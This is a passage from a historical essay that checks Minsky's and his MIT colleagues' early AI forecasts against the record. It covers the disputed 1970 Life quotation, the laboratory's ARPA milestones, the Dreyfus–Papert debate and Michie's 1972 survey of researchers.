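The article gives Minsky's age as 42, but he had turned 43 on 9 August 1970. Perhaps Darrach got the age wrong. If he did not, he talked to Minsky before that date, at least three months before publication, which is long enough for a writer working from thin notes to forget a caveat.

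### Three to eight years against a generation

The *Life* quotation is hard to reconcile with Minsky's textbook forecast of three years earlier. In November 1970, the generation he had predicted in the textbook still had 22 to 27 years to run. The quotation allows eight years at most, nearly two thirds less than even the lower figure. It also raises the standard from machines that enter most areas of mental work to one machine that can do whatever an average person can.

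The two forecasts can be reconciled. "Within a generation" only sets a limit, so someone who privately expected success by 1978 could honestly have written it. Minsky may also have become more hopeful. Winograd's SHRDLU was new in 1970 and a good reason for excitement, but it dealt only with toy blocks and could not yet handle an arch. Minsky and Papert did not know how hard that would be to add, so there was little basis for expecting a machine that could play office politics within eight years.

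The work on nursery rhymes supports the same conclusion. If the two-year effort went perfectly, a computer would understand *Mary Had a Little Lamb* in the fall of 1972. On the early end of the *Life* timetable, the same machine or its successor would be reading Shakespeare about a year later. In the same article, Papert made fun of how much a computer had to be told about a lamb.

Minsky's later recollections are less helpful. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, he said that Kubrick, while preparing *2001*, had asked him whether computers would be able to speak coherently by that year. Minsky recalled answering that their voices would be very good but that he doubted they would understand very well what they were saying. If he believed that in the mid-1960s, he could not have expected a machine to read Shakespeare by 1978. But he could hardly have written the 1967 sentence either,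 unless he counted understanding language among the few compartments of intellect that machines would not reach, which would be a strange exception. He was recalling the conversation decades later, and he pointed out in the interview that his answer had proved correct. The recollection makes him sound more cautious than his textbook does. His statement to Stork in the 1990s that the quotation was "made up" deserves some of the same skepticism. His 1970 denial does not, because he made it within weeks of talking to the reporter and would still have remembered what he had said.

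Darrach may have distorted something Minsky really said. This is at least as likely as an exact quotation or a pure invention, the two possibilities that much of the argument considers. Minsky had blamed the pace of AI on a shortage of skilled people and good machines, and it would have been in character for him to say that with enough good people the job could take as little as three to eight years. A reporter who liked flat statements could have kept the figure and dropped the condition. Minsky would then have been sincere in saying that he never made the forecast, and Darrach could have pointed to the number in his notebook. Minsky's later estimate of "from four to four hundred years", a formula he credited to McCarthy, shows how this could happen. Its low end is close to the *Life* figure, and it applied only if researchers worked really hard. However, Muehlhauser could trace the formula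 no further back than the late 1970s, so it does not prove what Minsky said in 1970.

Darrach or someone helping him probably did talk to Minsky, and the warnings about control are probably close to what Minsky thought. The three-to-eight-year figure is much less reliable, because Darrach seems to have embellished at least one scene in the same article, the figure conflicts with what Minsky had signed, and Minsky rejected it at once. The sentence is evidence of what millions of people read about AI in 1970, but the textbook is better evidence of what Minsky expected.

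### How the sentence spread without the denial

The quotation has long been repeated without mention of the dispute. Muehlhauser describes the article as a commonly cited source for the field's early hype, and lists of failed predictions often put the sentence directly after the one from 1967, as though Minsky had published both. This order suggests that he shortened his timetable from a generation to a few years, which he may never have done.

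*Life* had an enormous readership, while Minsky's rebuttal is known mainly through a few sentences in specialist histories. A writer who looks up the quotation can therefore find it at once but has to search for the rebuttal. *This week in The History of AI*, an online anniversary note, uses the quotation as its headline. The headline credits *Life* with quoting it, but drops the word "from" and does not mention that Minsky disowned it. The text of the note also calls the robot "Shakey the Dog", an error that is not in Darrach's article.

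Even careful writers have changed the wording. Muehlhauser, who sets out the case against the quotation at length, has Minsky saying that the machine "will be able to educate itself", where Darrach printed "will begin to educate itself". The difference is small, but it makes self-education something the machine could do rather than something it starts doing.

The remark about pets seems to have changed the most in retelling. In 2001, *American Heritage* described Minsky as boasting that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". In Darrach's version, Minsky gives no date and warns that if people lost control, they might be lucky to be kept as pets. The *Life* article is probably the source of the later version, in which case someone reversed the remark's meaning and added a deadline.

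## What the laboratory promised its funder, 1970 to 1973

In December 1970, a few weeks after the *Life* article came out, Minsky and Papert (1970) asked ARPA to continue funding their work. Their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* gives no date for human-level AI and is far more cautious than the magazine. Their proposals then became more specific, and by June 1973 they were describing particular tasks that they expected machines to perform within three years. These forecasts are easier to check than any others they put in writing.

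### A small child and a million statements

Minsky and Papert told ARPA that AI programs already did well by human standards on puzzles, games and other self-contained problems. On problems that required any understanding of space, time, economics or people's desires, they said, the programs "hardly approach the competence of a small child".

Minsky and Papert used a fable to illustrate the gap between a child's understanding of a story and a program's. A fox tells a crow holding meat in its beak that the crow has a lovely voice, and asks it to sing. The crow sings and drops the meat. A child who has followed the story can say whether the fox really admired the crow's voice. Programs of the time could not, even if someone rewrote the story in the simplest possible grammar. A program would need to know what flattery is, which requires knowing that people say things for reasons other than to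 state facts. It would also need to know that foxes in stories are cunning and that crows sing badly.

Minsky and Papert estimated how much knowledge a machine would need but gave no date for when it would be collected. They were convinced that a powerful intelligence could find its way around the real world with fewer than a million statements. They expected collecting these to take many person-years, and thought nobody could sensibly begin until researchers had convincing prototypes to choose from. As a hypothetical example, one person writing and testing 20 statements a day, 250 days a year, would produce 5,000 a year. At that rate, a million would take 200 person-years, or ten years for a team of 20 once the prototypes existed.

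They also thought that a machine might not need all of this knowledge to start with, because past some threshold, which they could not place, it could begin to learn by reading, arguing and experimenting. Minsky had made a similar argument in 1966, that a good enough program could improve itself. Someone who thought the threshold was low could have written this proposal and still hoped for a machine of average human intelligence by 1978. The comparison with a child therefore does not refute the *Life* figure, but it makes the figure look less like the considered view of a man who was telling his funder that the basic research was still ahead.

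The comparison also helped Minsky and Papert's request to ARPA. Many other groups were working on mechanical theorem proving, in which a program uses general rules of logic to derive conclusions from a list of statements. Minsky and Papert observed that such programs did fairly well with a small, carefully chosen list but stalled as the list grew. They wanted ARPA to fund research on everyday knowledge instead, so it suited them to stress how little of it programs had.

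### The SHRDLU conversation and its warnings

The showpiece of the 1970 proposal was a long typed conversation, dated 4 July, between a person and SHRDLU. The program's answers about its own behavior are especially impressive. When the person asked why it had picked up a small pyramid, it answered that it had done so to get rid of the pyramid. Asked why again, it said that it had been clearing a cube. Each further "why" produced a larger goal, until the program replied that the person had asked it to. SHRDLU could do this because it recorded its goals and which larger goal each one served, so it answered each "why" by moving one step up the record.

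Minsky and Papert printed warnings before and after the conversation. They wrote that it "cleverly exhibits its virtues in a particular situation" and that the program would do worse if the person changed the subject. SHRDLU's vocabulary was very small, and the conversation used most of it. SHRDLU could not discuss how the faces of a block relate to its edges. Minsky and Papert added that only time would tell which extensions would be hardest.

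A version of the conversation that Minsky and Papert sent to ARPA in October 1971 shows another limit. Asked whether a block could support a pyramid, SHRDLU answered yes, because it found an example in the scene. Asked whether a pyramid could support another pyramid, it answered that it didn't know. When the person then told it to stack up two pyramids, it tried and failed. A child can see from a pyramid's shape that nothing will balance on the point. SHRDLU's programs contained enough information about support to make the attempt fail, but it could not inspect them to answer the general question.

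### From toy blocks to circuit boards

In the October 1971 proposal, Minsky and Papert also admitted that their robot research, though very productive for AI, had not done enough to stimulate practical work on advanced automation. They proposed to design a small, complete robotics laboratory that other centers could copy.

In *Mini-Robot Proposal to ARPA*, Minsky forecast that increasingly sophisticated automation would become practical "during the next decade", in established industries and in new areas, at a rate that would depend heavily on research programs. This forecast was very unlikely to fail, because automation has become more sophisticated in most decades, and if progress was slow, Minsky could have blamed a lack of research money.

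In January 1973 the laboratory chose a more specific target, a robot that would assemble and repair electronic circuit boards (Minsky and Papert, 1973, *Proposal to Arpa for Continuation of Micro-Automation Development*). Its first job would be to pick the right components from a scattered collection on a table, bend their wire leads if necessary and put them into the right holes. Later, a user would ask it to replace a bad diode. The robot would find the diode by sight, clip its leads, melt the solder and pull out the ends while sensing resistance. It would then check that the holes were clear, insert the new diode by sight and touch, solder it and inspect the joints.

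They expected much of their work on blocks to carry over to circuit boards. Their programs located a block partly from its relation to the surface it rested on, and a circuit board is a simple flat surface. Ordinary industrial hands with parallel jaws could hold most components after small changes. Programs that traced the edges of a block to its corners would need only slight modification to trace a printed wire to its hole, and a robot in the laboratory had already turned cranks and screwed on nuts by feel. They conceded that programs were still poor at analyzing curved surfaces and highlights, which is necessary for inspecting solder. But they thought the command to replace a resistor would generalize to removing an engine, grinding its valves and putting it back.

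### The three-year milestones

The most testable forecasts came five months later. In *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, Minsky and Papert (1973) conceded that earlier proposals had not given a clear picture of the laboratory's projects or their practical consequences. This time they listed milestones, demonstrations that would show whether the work had succeeded. They declined to date each one but wrote that they "would be surprised if any of them took as much as three years", which meant they expected all of them by June 1976.

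The main milestone extended the diode repair. A person would tell the machine in ordinary English that they thought a diode on the board, probably the third in the row on the left, was defective, and ask it to check the diode and replace it if necessary. Minsky and Papert set three conditions to rule out tricks. The machine could not have a diagram or any other prior knowledge of the board. It had to see the board without the help of special marks. The person could use any wording that a "not particularly smart" human technician would find clear.

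Under these conditions the machine must first work out that "I think" and "probably" mean the person may be wrong, both about the fault and about which diode has it. Then it has to find the row on the left, count along it and confirm that the third part is a diode. "Check" means it must test the part, perhaps by touching a probe to one of its leads or disconnecting it from the board. The machine should remove the diode and solder in another only if the diode fails. If the diode is good, a sensible technician would suspect its neighbors, but the proposal doesn't specify whether the machine must do so.

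Minsky and Papert were "firmly committed" to this milestone because they were sure it was within the state of the art. They said some of the other milestones were easier and some much harder, but the three-year remark covered them all.

One of the others was a robot that could make a cup of instant coffee. A student, Robert Woodham, had planned it in detail. A person would ask for coffee in any of the usual ways, and the cups, coffee pot, sugar cubes, cream and spoon could be anywhere on a table. The robot would have to watch the dark edge of the liquid rise in the cup, and notice if the cup was already full or had fallen over. Woodham thought stirring with a spoon was essentially the same skill as tightening a nut with a wrench, so making coffee would be useful practice for factory work. He planned to start with flat-sided cups and pots, because existing vision programs could handle those.

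Another milestone was to extend SHRDLU by describing the extension to it in English. SHRDLU could already learn a new word if the definition used things it knew about, and it built a steeple after a person defined one this way. Minsky and Papert wanted it to acquire abilities that Winograd had not programmed, each of which would help it understand the next description. They said this would be harder than their other goals for understanding English.

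It is unclear how confident they were. If there were ten milestones, each with an independent 90 percent chance of success in time, the probability that all ten would succeed would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. To be 90 percent sure of all ten, they would have needed about 99 percent confidence in each. The chances were not really independent, since several milestones depended on the same advances in vision or language, and that lowers the confidence they needed in each. Even so, taken literally, the sentence is a very strong forecast. They may have meant only that no single milestone looked like more than three years' work.

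### Fewer parts than an Apollo mission

The diode test was also meant to answer a worry that Minsky and Papert expected in their readers. They held that intelligence consists of many interacting parts that researchers must understand separately, with no single principle behind them. ARPA might reasonably ask whether there were tens of these parts or millions. Minsky and Papert answered informally that intelligence had many subsystems, but fewer than an Apollo mission, and that the topics the laboratory had already considered made up "a significant fraction" of what was necessary.

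This is the closest the June 1973 proposal comes to a forecast of human-level AI, but it is hard to derive a date from it. The group had been at work for about 15 years. At the same pace, it would finish the list in 1988 if the significant fraction was a half, or in 2033 if it was a fifth. The laboratory also had not necessarily solved every topic it had considered.

Another weakness of the comparison with Apollo is that nobody had a list of the parts of intelligence. NASA's engineers could list a spacecraft's subsystems because they had designed them, but Minsky and Papert could count only the parts of intelligence they had thought of. They seem to have seen that the claim needed evidence, because they told ARPA that one purpose of demonstrations like the diode repair was to show that "the numbers can be contained". By their own reasoning, a failure to repair the circuit board would be some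 evidence that the numbers were larger than they believed.

### A longer timetable by September

The laboratory sent ARPA another plan in September 1973. It describes the previous proposal as barely six months old, so the June text had probably reached the agency in the spring. Patrick Winston, by then the laboratory's director, and his colleague Berthold Horn drafted the part on circuit repair. In the *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Intelligent Automata and Micro-Automation* (1973), they broke the work into dated stages:

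- July 1974: recognize electronic components and analyze the layout of printed circuits.
- December 1974: touch test probes to points on a circuit, and pour liquids under visual control.
- December 1975: diagnose a simple malfunction and physically replace defective parts.
- December 1977: connect the robot to a program that understands English, match physical components to verbal descriptions, and assemble a whole kit.

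To pass the diode test, the machine must match a component to a verbal description such as "the third in the row on the left". On this timetable, it would not do so until 18 months after the June proposal's limit. The robot might have taken simple English orders before the full connection was ready, but that would not have met the June conditions, which required free English. Minsky and Papert had said they would be surprised by a delay of three years, but within months their colleagues were planning on more than four. The laboratory warned that some of the new estimates might prove too short.

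### Where the milestones stood in June 1976

None of the ten milestones appears to have been achieved in full by the deadline. The table gives the nearest known achievement for each. "Not done" means that no memo, thesis or film from the laboratory is known to report a success.

| Milestone | Nearest known achievement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check and replace a diode on an order in English | Separate programs and robots that each did part of the job | Partly done |
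| See badly lit scenes with the help of shadows | Programs that coped with moderately complicated shadows in well-controlled scenes | Partly done |
| Fill in what a speaker leaves unsaid | Programs that guessed at motives and causes, but from specially coded statements instead of English | Partly done |
| Take advice in English on where to look | SHRDLU's English and the vision programs, working separately | Not done |
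| Learn in English a new strategy for handling blocks | SHRDLU's ability to learn definitions and simple facts | Not done |
| Extend SHRDLU in English | The same | Not done |
| Use tenses, possibility and reports of other people's beliefs | SHRDLU's answers about the order of its past actions | Not done |
| Make instant coffee | Woodham's plan | Not done |
| Warn a person close to the edge of a platform | None known | Not done |
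| Describe a drawing or cartoon in words | None known | Not done |

The laboratory made the most progress on separate abilities the repair robot would need. Lozano-Perez (1973), in *Finding Components on a Circuit Board*, described programs that recognized resistors. He had closely studied how resistors appear in a camera's brightness readings, and his programs revised their identification of an object as they gathered evidence. By 1975 the laboratory also had a robot that assembled a bearing. According to MIT CSAIL's *Assembling a Radial Bearing*, a note on a film of the demonstration, a cart brought the parts, and the arm found the one it needed and screwed it in to a preset tightness. This was progress in manipulation, but the laboratory had programmed the robot for that one product, and the diode test required a machine that could handle an unfamiliar board.

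Vision was further behind. Eugene Freuder, whom the June 1973 proposal had assigned to plan a new vision system, reported on one in the month the three years ran out. His *Computer System for Visual Recognition Using Active Knowledge* (1976) uses a hammer as its example. If the program finds something that looks like a handle, it concludes that the handle may belong to a hammer and works out where the head should be. This is a sensible way to use knowledge in vision, but a hammer is one large, familiar object with two main parts, whereas a circuit board holds many small objects that look alike.

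Even the laboratory's optimists agreed that machine vision was weak. In *Orienting Silicon Integrated Circuit Chips for Lead Bonding*, a paper on aligning chips so that wires could be attached, Horn named the cost of computing and "our feeble understanding of images" as two obstacles to industrial vision. He believed that both were quickly disappearing, but his description of the second suggests that no one had yet passed the diode test.

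The lack of reports does not prove that nobody succeeded. A student could have written a program that handled tenses better than SHRDLU and never published it. But the laboratory filmed the assembly of a bearing, so it is much less likely to have built a robot that made coffee or mended circuits on request without reporting it.

A better defense is that the laboratory changed its plans, and an abandoned project is not a fair test of a forecast. Winston's *Proposal to the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (1976) gives the substance of a request he submitted in June 1975, a year before the deadline. He asked for money for large databases and "intelligent terminals", applications of vision and manipulation, basic studies in AI, and a computer designed to run the programming language LISP. These new priorities may explain why nobody finished the coffee maker. They are a weaker excuse for the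 circuit repair, because vision and manipulation were still on the list and Minsky and Papert had called themselves firmly committed to the repair work.

### Why the blocks world was hard to extend

The milestones assumed that programs built for toy blocks could grow into programs for larger worlds. Minsky and Papert had already told ARPA in October 1971 why this might be difficult. The simplest way to extend a program, they said, was to add one thing at a time. A new kind of object was easy to add, but a new relation, such as "next to", was harder. The programmer had to write procedures for using it, then revise the old rules so that they used it when, and only when, it mattered. The new rules needed pointers back to the old ones, and the meanings of some words had to change.

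This work can grow faster than the program. If every relation might affect every other, 10 relations make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Most pairs won't matter, but somebody has to check them. Sometimes an addition also contradicts an assumption made throughout the program, as the arch did in SHRDLU.

Minsky and Papert reported in June 1973 that another student, Scott Fahlman, was finishing a program that handled physical support much better. It could plan to use scaffolds and counterweights to hold up a half-built structure. This provided some of what SHRDLU lacked, but Fahlman wrote a separate specialist program instead of extending Winograd's.

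A program must also keep track of what each action changes. When SHRDLU moved a block, a rule deleted its record that the old support was holding the block up. Minsky and Papert pointed out that painting a block should not delete that record. Without such rules, the program would have to recompute every relation in the scene after every action, which they named as a common reason why programs succeed on toy problems and fail on real ones. A programmer can foresee nearly everything that an action changes in a scene of blocks. This is harder with electronics, where unsoldering a diode breaks an electrical path, opens two holes and may loosen the part beside it.

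Blocks were also easier for a program to recognize than most objects, because a few numbers for position and size define a block completely. The laboratory's vision system worked only on objects with flat, uniform faces, while electronic parts are curved, shiny and often striped. SHRDLU needed no vision, because its blocks were simulated and its list of what was on the table was always right. A program that works from a camera has to allow for errors in reading the scene.

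Language had been easy for a similar reason, since nobody in the blocks world has motives or leaves out the point of a story. The June 1973 proposal gives examples from outside that world. Anyone told that a club grew and soon needed a bigger clubhouse understands that the first event caused the second, though the speaker never said so. A program told that a man shot a pig in the pen must recognize that "in the pen" gives a location, not the part of the pig that was hit, as "in the heart" would. Drew McDermott was writing a program, TOPLE, to make guesses of this kind, but it took statements in a logical notation instead of English. The diode order raises the same difficulty in a task that looks purely technical, because the machine has to judge how far to trust someone who says "I think".

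Minsky and Papert had two answers to all this. One was to keep each small world intact and write advice that connected it to others, so that a program about the uses of boxes could call on the blocks program to build them. Nobody had yet done this when they proposed it in 1971. The other was to make the knowledge more general. Their student Gerald Sussman was working on HACKER, a program that repaired its own mistakes. Asked to put a blue block on a green one that had a pyramid on top, an early version might clear the green block by setting the pyramid on the blue one. It could then no longer move the blue block, because it could lift only one object at a time. Instead of adding a rule about pyramids, Sussman gave the program a way to protect whatever conditions its main goal required while it worked on a smaller goal. The same method applies to other tasks, such as assembling furniture.

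HACKER is the best evidence for their optimism, because the advice was general. But Sussman had tried it on blocks, where the conditions worth protecting were few and easy to state. Minsky and Papert could also fairly say that the blocks world had never been meant as a product. They called it a "culture medium" for ideas, and some of the ideas spread. By June 1973 researchers at Stanford, Carnegie-Mellon and Edinburgh were using programming languages similar to PLANNER, the one behind SHRDLU. The programs themselves spread much less, and the three-year limit depended on them.

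### Promises in a request for money

Minsky and Papert were competing for ARPA's money, which gave them reason to promise a great deal. They also had reason to promise little, because they would soon be asking the same officials for more, and those officials could ask what had become of the last set of plans. The comparison with a small child led directly to a request for research on everyday knowledge, and the admission about robotics led directly to a request for a robotics laboratory that others could copy. These apparent confessions are therefore weaker evidence of candor than the warnings around the SHRDLU conversation. Those warnings made the laboratory's most impressive program look less impressive, and their only benefit to Minsky and Papert was that nobody could later accuse them of having hidden its limits.

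Minsky and Papert more likely believed in the three-year limit than used it as salesmanship. It appeared in the first proposal in which they set out to be concrete, which may mean that ARPA wanted something definite. But they would still be applying to ARPA in 1976, so they had little to gain from a date they knew to be false. Within months, the laboratory also gave ARPA a longer timetable for the same repair robot, which would have been careless if it were trying to deceive the agency. Winston and Horn, who had to plan the work stage by stage, probably arrived at a more realistic date.

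Neither the December 1970 proposal nor the June 1973 one gives a date for human-level AI, although Minsky had published one in 1967. If he privately expected a machine of average human intelligence by 1978, he left out the most valuable thing he could have offered a defense agency. The omission is only slight evidence against the *Life* figure, because he had good reason to keep a hunch out of proposals that officials would hold him to, even if he was willing to share it with a reporter.

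## What colleagues and critics thought at the time

Scientists who knew the MIT group's work argued with Minsky about his optimism from the start. Their comments from the 1960s and early 1970s are a good test of whether the forecasts were reasonable, because the scientists did not yet know how the forecasts would turn out.

### "How long do we have to wait?"

John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, gave one of the lectures in the 1961 MIT series that Greenberger published. He began by admitting that he was no expert on computers, then described some things that AI programs could not do. Muehlhauser reprints parts of the discussion that followed.

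McCarthy told Pierce that he was right about the computer applications of the day but that his "general picture of things is almost completely false", because he treated a fast-moving field as if it stood still. Pierce said he was "not at all converted" and answered him point by point.

Minsky then said that the IBM 704, a scientific computer from 1954, was solving problems about ten times as difficult as it had in 1958 or 1959. He thought it possible, though doubtful, that a 704 with a larger memory "could be as intelligent as man in fairly broad areas". He also offered to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person, and that it would eventually read handwriting faster too.

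The 704 in Minsky's remark did about 12,000 arithmetic operations a second. If that was nearly enough for human intelligence, as he thought, the field mainly needed better programs, which could arrive at any time. Later experience suggests that it also needed much faster machines. A modern language model with 50 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 100 billion operations for each word it writes, which would take a 704 about three months. A program that needs far fewer operations might exist, but nobody has found one.

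"These are nice bets," Pierce replied, "but how long do we have to wait?" He asked whether he would live that long, and complained that people liked to talk about future events that nobody could prove would not happen. He thought such talk "good clean fun". His objection applies to most of Minsky's early statements, which are impossible to score because they had no deadline. Before he died in 2002, Pierce saw machines read print faster than people, but he did not see one as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas.

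Pierce's skepticism is also hard to score, because he said he did not know what was going to happen and never committed himself to a date or even a direction. He ended with a joke about the head of NASA, who had described on television a step-by-step plan in which each stage depended on the one after it.

### Shannon's more reserved view

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, spoke on the same panel. He described a chart by his friend Ed Moore that arranged computer scientists by their opinion of computers. People on the left thought computers already came close to thinking, and people on the right saw them as glorified slide rules. Moore had put Shannon "a little left of center". Shannon put Pierce near the middle.

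Shannon agreed that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it. But the imitation might be extremely slow, and someone would first have to describe the brain exactly and in full, which nobody could do. He also noted that computers of the time did one small operation after another and failed if a single wire was wrong, while the brain seemed to do many things at once and kept working when parts of it failed. He concluded that recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple job. He thought such a machine might be very hard to invent.

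That is a fair description of an artificial neural network, in which the ability to recognize a face is spread over many connections. Shannon was partly wrong, because neural networks run as programs on digital computers. But they run mostly on chips that do thousands of calculations at once, which are closer to the machine he had in mind than the 704 was.

In 1963 Shannon expected "remarkable advances" in the next ten or twenty years from heuristic programming, the MIT group's approach. He did not expect much that was spectacular from simulated nerve networks in the next decade or two, because the simulations had a few thousand cells at most and the brain, by his figure, had ten billion. That forecast held up through 1983, the end of the period it covered. Minsky's claim, in a footnote of January 1961, that such networks would "never" compete with designed programs looks worse by comparison.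 Shannon wrote that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

Other supporters of the field were also cautious. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, thought it entirely possible that machines would outdo the brain at most things "in due course". He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that it would be 1980 before machines could do much militarily significant thinking on their own. Until then, he wanted to develop close partnerships between people and computers. He allowed five years to build them and 15 to use them, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He later started ARPA's funding of the MIT group, evidently without needing a firm date for human-level AI. Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, observed that it was easy to make sweeping projections after looking closely at the programs,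 but that the researchers had "a hard if exhilarating time ahead".

### Dreyfus's argument, premise by premise

The most thorough critic was Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT. Brey (2001) recounts that the RAND Corporation hired him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to assess the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon.

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) opened with forecasts that Simon had made in 1957. Simon had said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Dreyfus set out to see how close these forecasts were to coming true with two years left.

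He argued that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had begun well and then stalled, while pattern recognition had been difficult from the start. Newell, Shaw and Simon's logic program had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous treatise on logic in 1957, but by the end of 1962 Newell had admitted that most of the problems of organizing such programs were still unsolved. Their chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves in October 1960. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, now called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim".

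Dreyfus also doubted some of the reported successes. A leading researcher had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years have failed to notice". Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who published it around the year 300.

The next premise was that a method's early success does not show that it will reach the final goal. Dreyfus wrote that, by the field's own definition of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim to have made progress toward the moon. He could go on to climb taller trees, but none would get him there.

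His reason for thinking that AI was in the climber's position was that people rely on abilities the programs lacked. He took his evidence from chess players, problem solvers and ordinary speech:

- **Noticing without checking.** In a transcript that Simon had published, a chess player says he notices that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended. People consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so he could not have gone through every piece and every possible defender. Dreyfus thought that a vague awareness of the whole board had drawn the player's attention to the rook, and that only then did he work through particular moves. Chess programs could do only the working through.
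- **Telling what matters.** Newell, Shaw and Simon had a program that planned its proofs by ignoring minor changes to a formula. But the programmers had already sorted its 12 permitted operations into eight essential ones and four inessential ones. The insight was theirs, and the program only searched.
- **Living with ambiguity.** "Stand near me" can mean a few inches to a child in a crowd and a mile to a fellow scientist at a bomb test, and neither listener needs an exact distance. Dreyfus also borrowed an example from the translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Anyone who reads that a child's toy box "was in the pen" knows that it was in a playpen, because a box does not fit inside a writing pen.

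Dreyfus thought that recognizing patterns such as faces took all of these abilities at once, and that the other fields would be stuck until someone solved pattern recognition.

Dreyfus then argued that nobody had given a good reason to believe these abilities consist of small, definite steps that a programmer could write down. When a person's account of solving a problem left out steps the program had taken, researchers assumed the person had performed them unconsciously. Newell and Simon had found five places where a student's reasoning differed from their program's and treated them as details to fix, but Dreyfus saw them as evidence that the student was thinking in some other way.

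He concluded that important progress on these abilities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. He did not say intelligent machines were impossible, and he gave no date.

If programs lacked abilities that ordinary thinking depends on, and nobody knew how to supply them, that was a strong reason to doubt a forecast of human-level AI within a generation, even if those abilities do consist of small steps. The argument's much stronger conclusion about all digital computers depends on the claim that the abilities do not consist of small steps. It also requires a reason to think that no digital method could produce the same results.

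### Papert's reply

Papert (1968) answered Dreyfus on behalf of the field in an angry laboratory memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, which he marked as a draft. He accused Dreyfus of getting his facts wrong almost every time and of insulting Simon, whose published papers Papert considered models of self-criticism. He also separated three claims that he thought Dreyfus kept mixing up: that there is some limit to what machines can do, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what programs had already achieved.

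Papert thought Dreyfus's claim about a limit on machines showed little, because people have limits too. Dreyfus had written that a machine picking a winner at the races would have to leave out some factors, such as whether a horse was allergic to goldenrod, and so would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that any person would also leave things out. He accused Dreyfus of the "superhuman human fallacy", comparing real machines with an idealized human.

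Papert answered the charge that the field had stagnated by saying that Dreyfus's examples came almost entirely from an anthology of its earliest papers. Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Papert arranged for him to play Greenblatt's program at MIT, and the program beat him soundly. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. Papert replied that Dreyfus had used that fact to support a prediction that digital computers would make no significant progress on such problems.

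Papert's main charge in the memo was that Dreyfus took his own inability to think of a method as proof that none existed. Dreyfus had argued that if the meaning of each word depends on the context, and the context depends on the words, a computer can never get started. As a counterexample, Papert offered two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither unknown can be found without the other, yet a schoolchild can work out that x is 100 and y is 1.

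Papert also found a plain arithmetic error. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. With about seven legal moves at each turn, there are 7²⁰ sequences, or roughly 80 million billion. A computer that examined a million of them every second would need about 2,500 years to choose one move. Papert thought it typical of Dreyfus to ignore quantities in this way. Dreyfus never asked whether a computer a thousand or a million times larger might succeed where the small machines of the 1950s had failed.

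Papert thought progress was slow because a truly intelligent system would have to be very large. He listed four kinds of barrier: things that no finite machine can do, gaps in theory, shortage of money and shortage of talented people. He thought money and people mattered most for building a mildly intelligent robot. This was close to Minsky's opinion of about 1964 that the field lacked only qualified effort and better machines. Such a view leads naturally to short forecasts, because a government can supply money quickly if it wants to.

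### Who was right about what

Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's deadline for chess, since no computer was world champion in 1967, but Papert was right that computers could master the game. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining some 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may have described correctly how a person notices an undefended rook, but the computer could win without noticing things that way. His argument is weakest here, because a task may not require the ability that people use for it. Papert had already made this point about checkers, where a simple program could match players who felt they were relying on intuition.

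Papert was also right that the size of the computer mattered and that Dreyfus's conclusion about digital computers was unproven. That conclusion has since turned out to be false. Language models that run on digital computers easily tell a playpen from a fountain pen. Muehlhauser, who thinks Dreyfus was largely correct for roughly the right reasons, takes Dreyfus's "digital computer" to mean a computer programmed with 1960s methods. Much of the argument holds up on that reading, but the reading fits poorly with Dreyfus's statement that the field needed an entirely different sort of computer.

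Dreyfus was right about the methods of the 1960s. Researchers did not get from blocks and algebra problems to everyday language by writing more rules. He had also said that a machine could understand ordinary language only if its programmers enabled it to learn about the world, and today's language models acquire nearly all their knowledge by learning. Papert had mocked the "romantic" researchers who hoped that intelligence would emerge from randomly connected machines that organized themselves, but modern neural networks begin with random connections and develop their abilities in training. A gap in theory was therefore a much bigger barrier than Papert allowed, although the eventual solution also took enormous amounts of money and many people.

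Dreyfus had much better judgment about whether the programs of the day were a sign that human-level AI was near, which is the question that matters most for Minsky's forecasts. Less than three years after the memo, Minsky and Papert were telling ARPA that programs lacked a small child's understanding of everyday life, much as Dreyfus had said. Unlike Dreyfus, they still believed that researchers could collect the missing knowledge and write it down.

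### The 1972 survey, scored

Donald Michie's survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is a better guide to what the rest of the field expected than an argument between two men at MIT. Michie, who worked in Edinburgh's machine intelligence department, published the results as a graph in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), and Firschein and colleagues put them into a more readable form the same year. Michie did not explain how he chose the people he asked. All of them worked in or near the field, so they were probably more hopeful than computer scientists in general.

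| Expected wait for adult human-level AI | Share of answers | Dates, counting from 1972 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 | Wrong |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 | Wrong |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 | Right |

The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. Only the middle group's deadline leaves room for argument. By the end of 2022 the best chatbots could discuss almost any subject, but nobody could have left one to do an ordinary office job for a day. The survey also does not separate people who were thinking of 2020 from those who were thinking of 1995, though the former were far closer. The largest group's answer, "more than 50 years", was the easiest to get right because it covers 2030 and 2500 equally well. It may also have been the only suitable answer for people who thought human-level AI would never happen.

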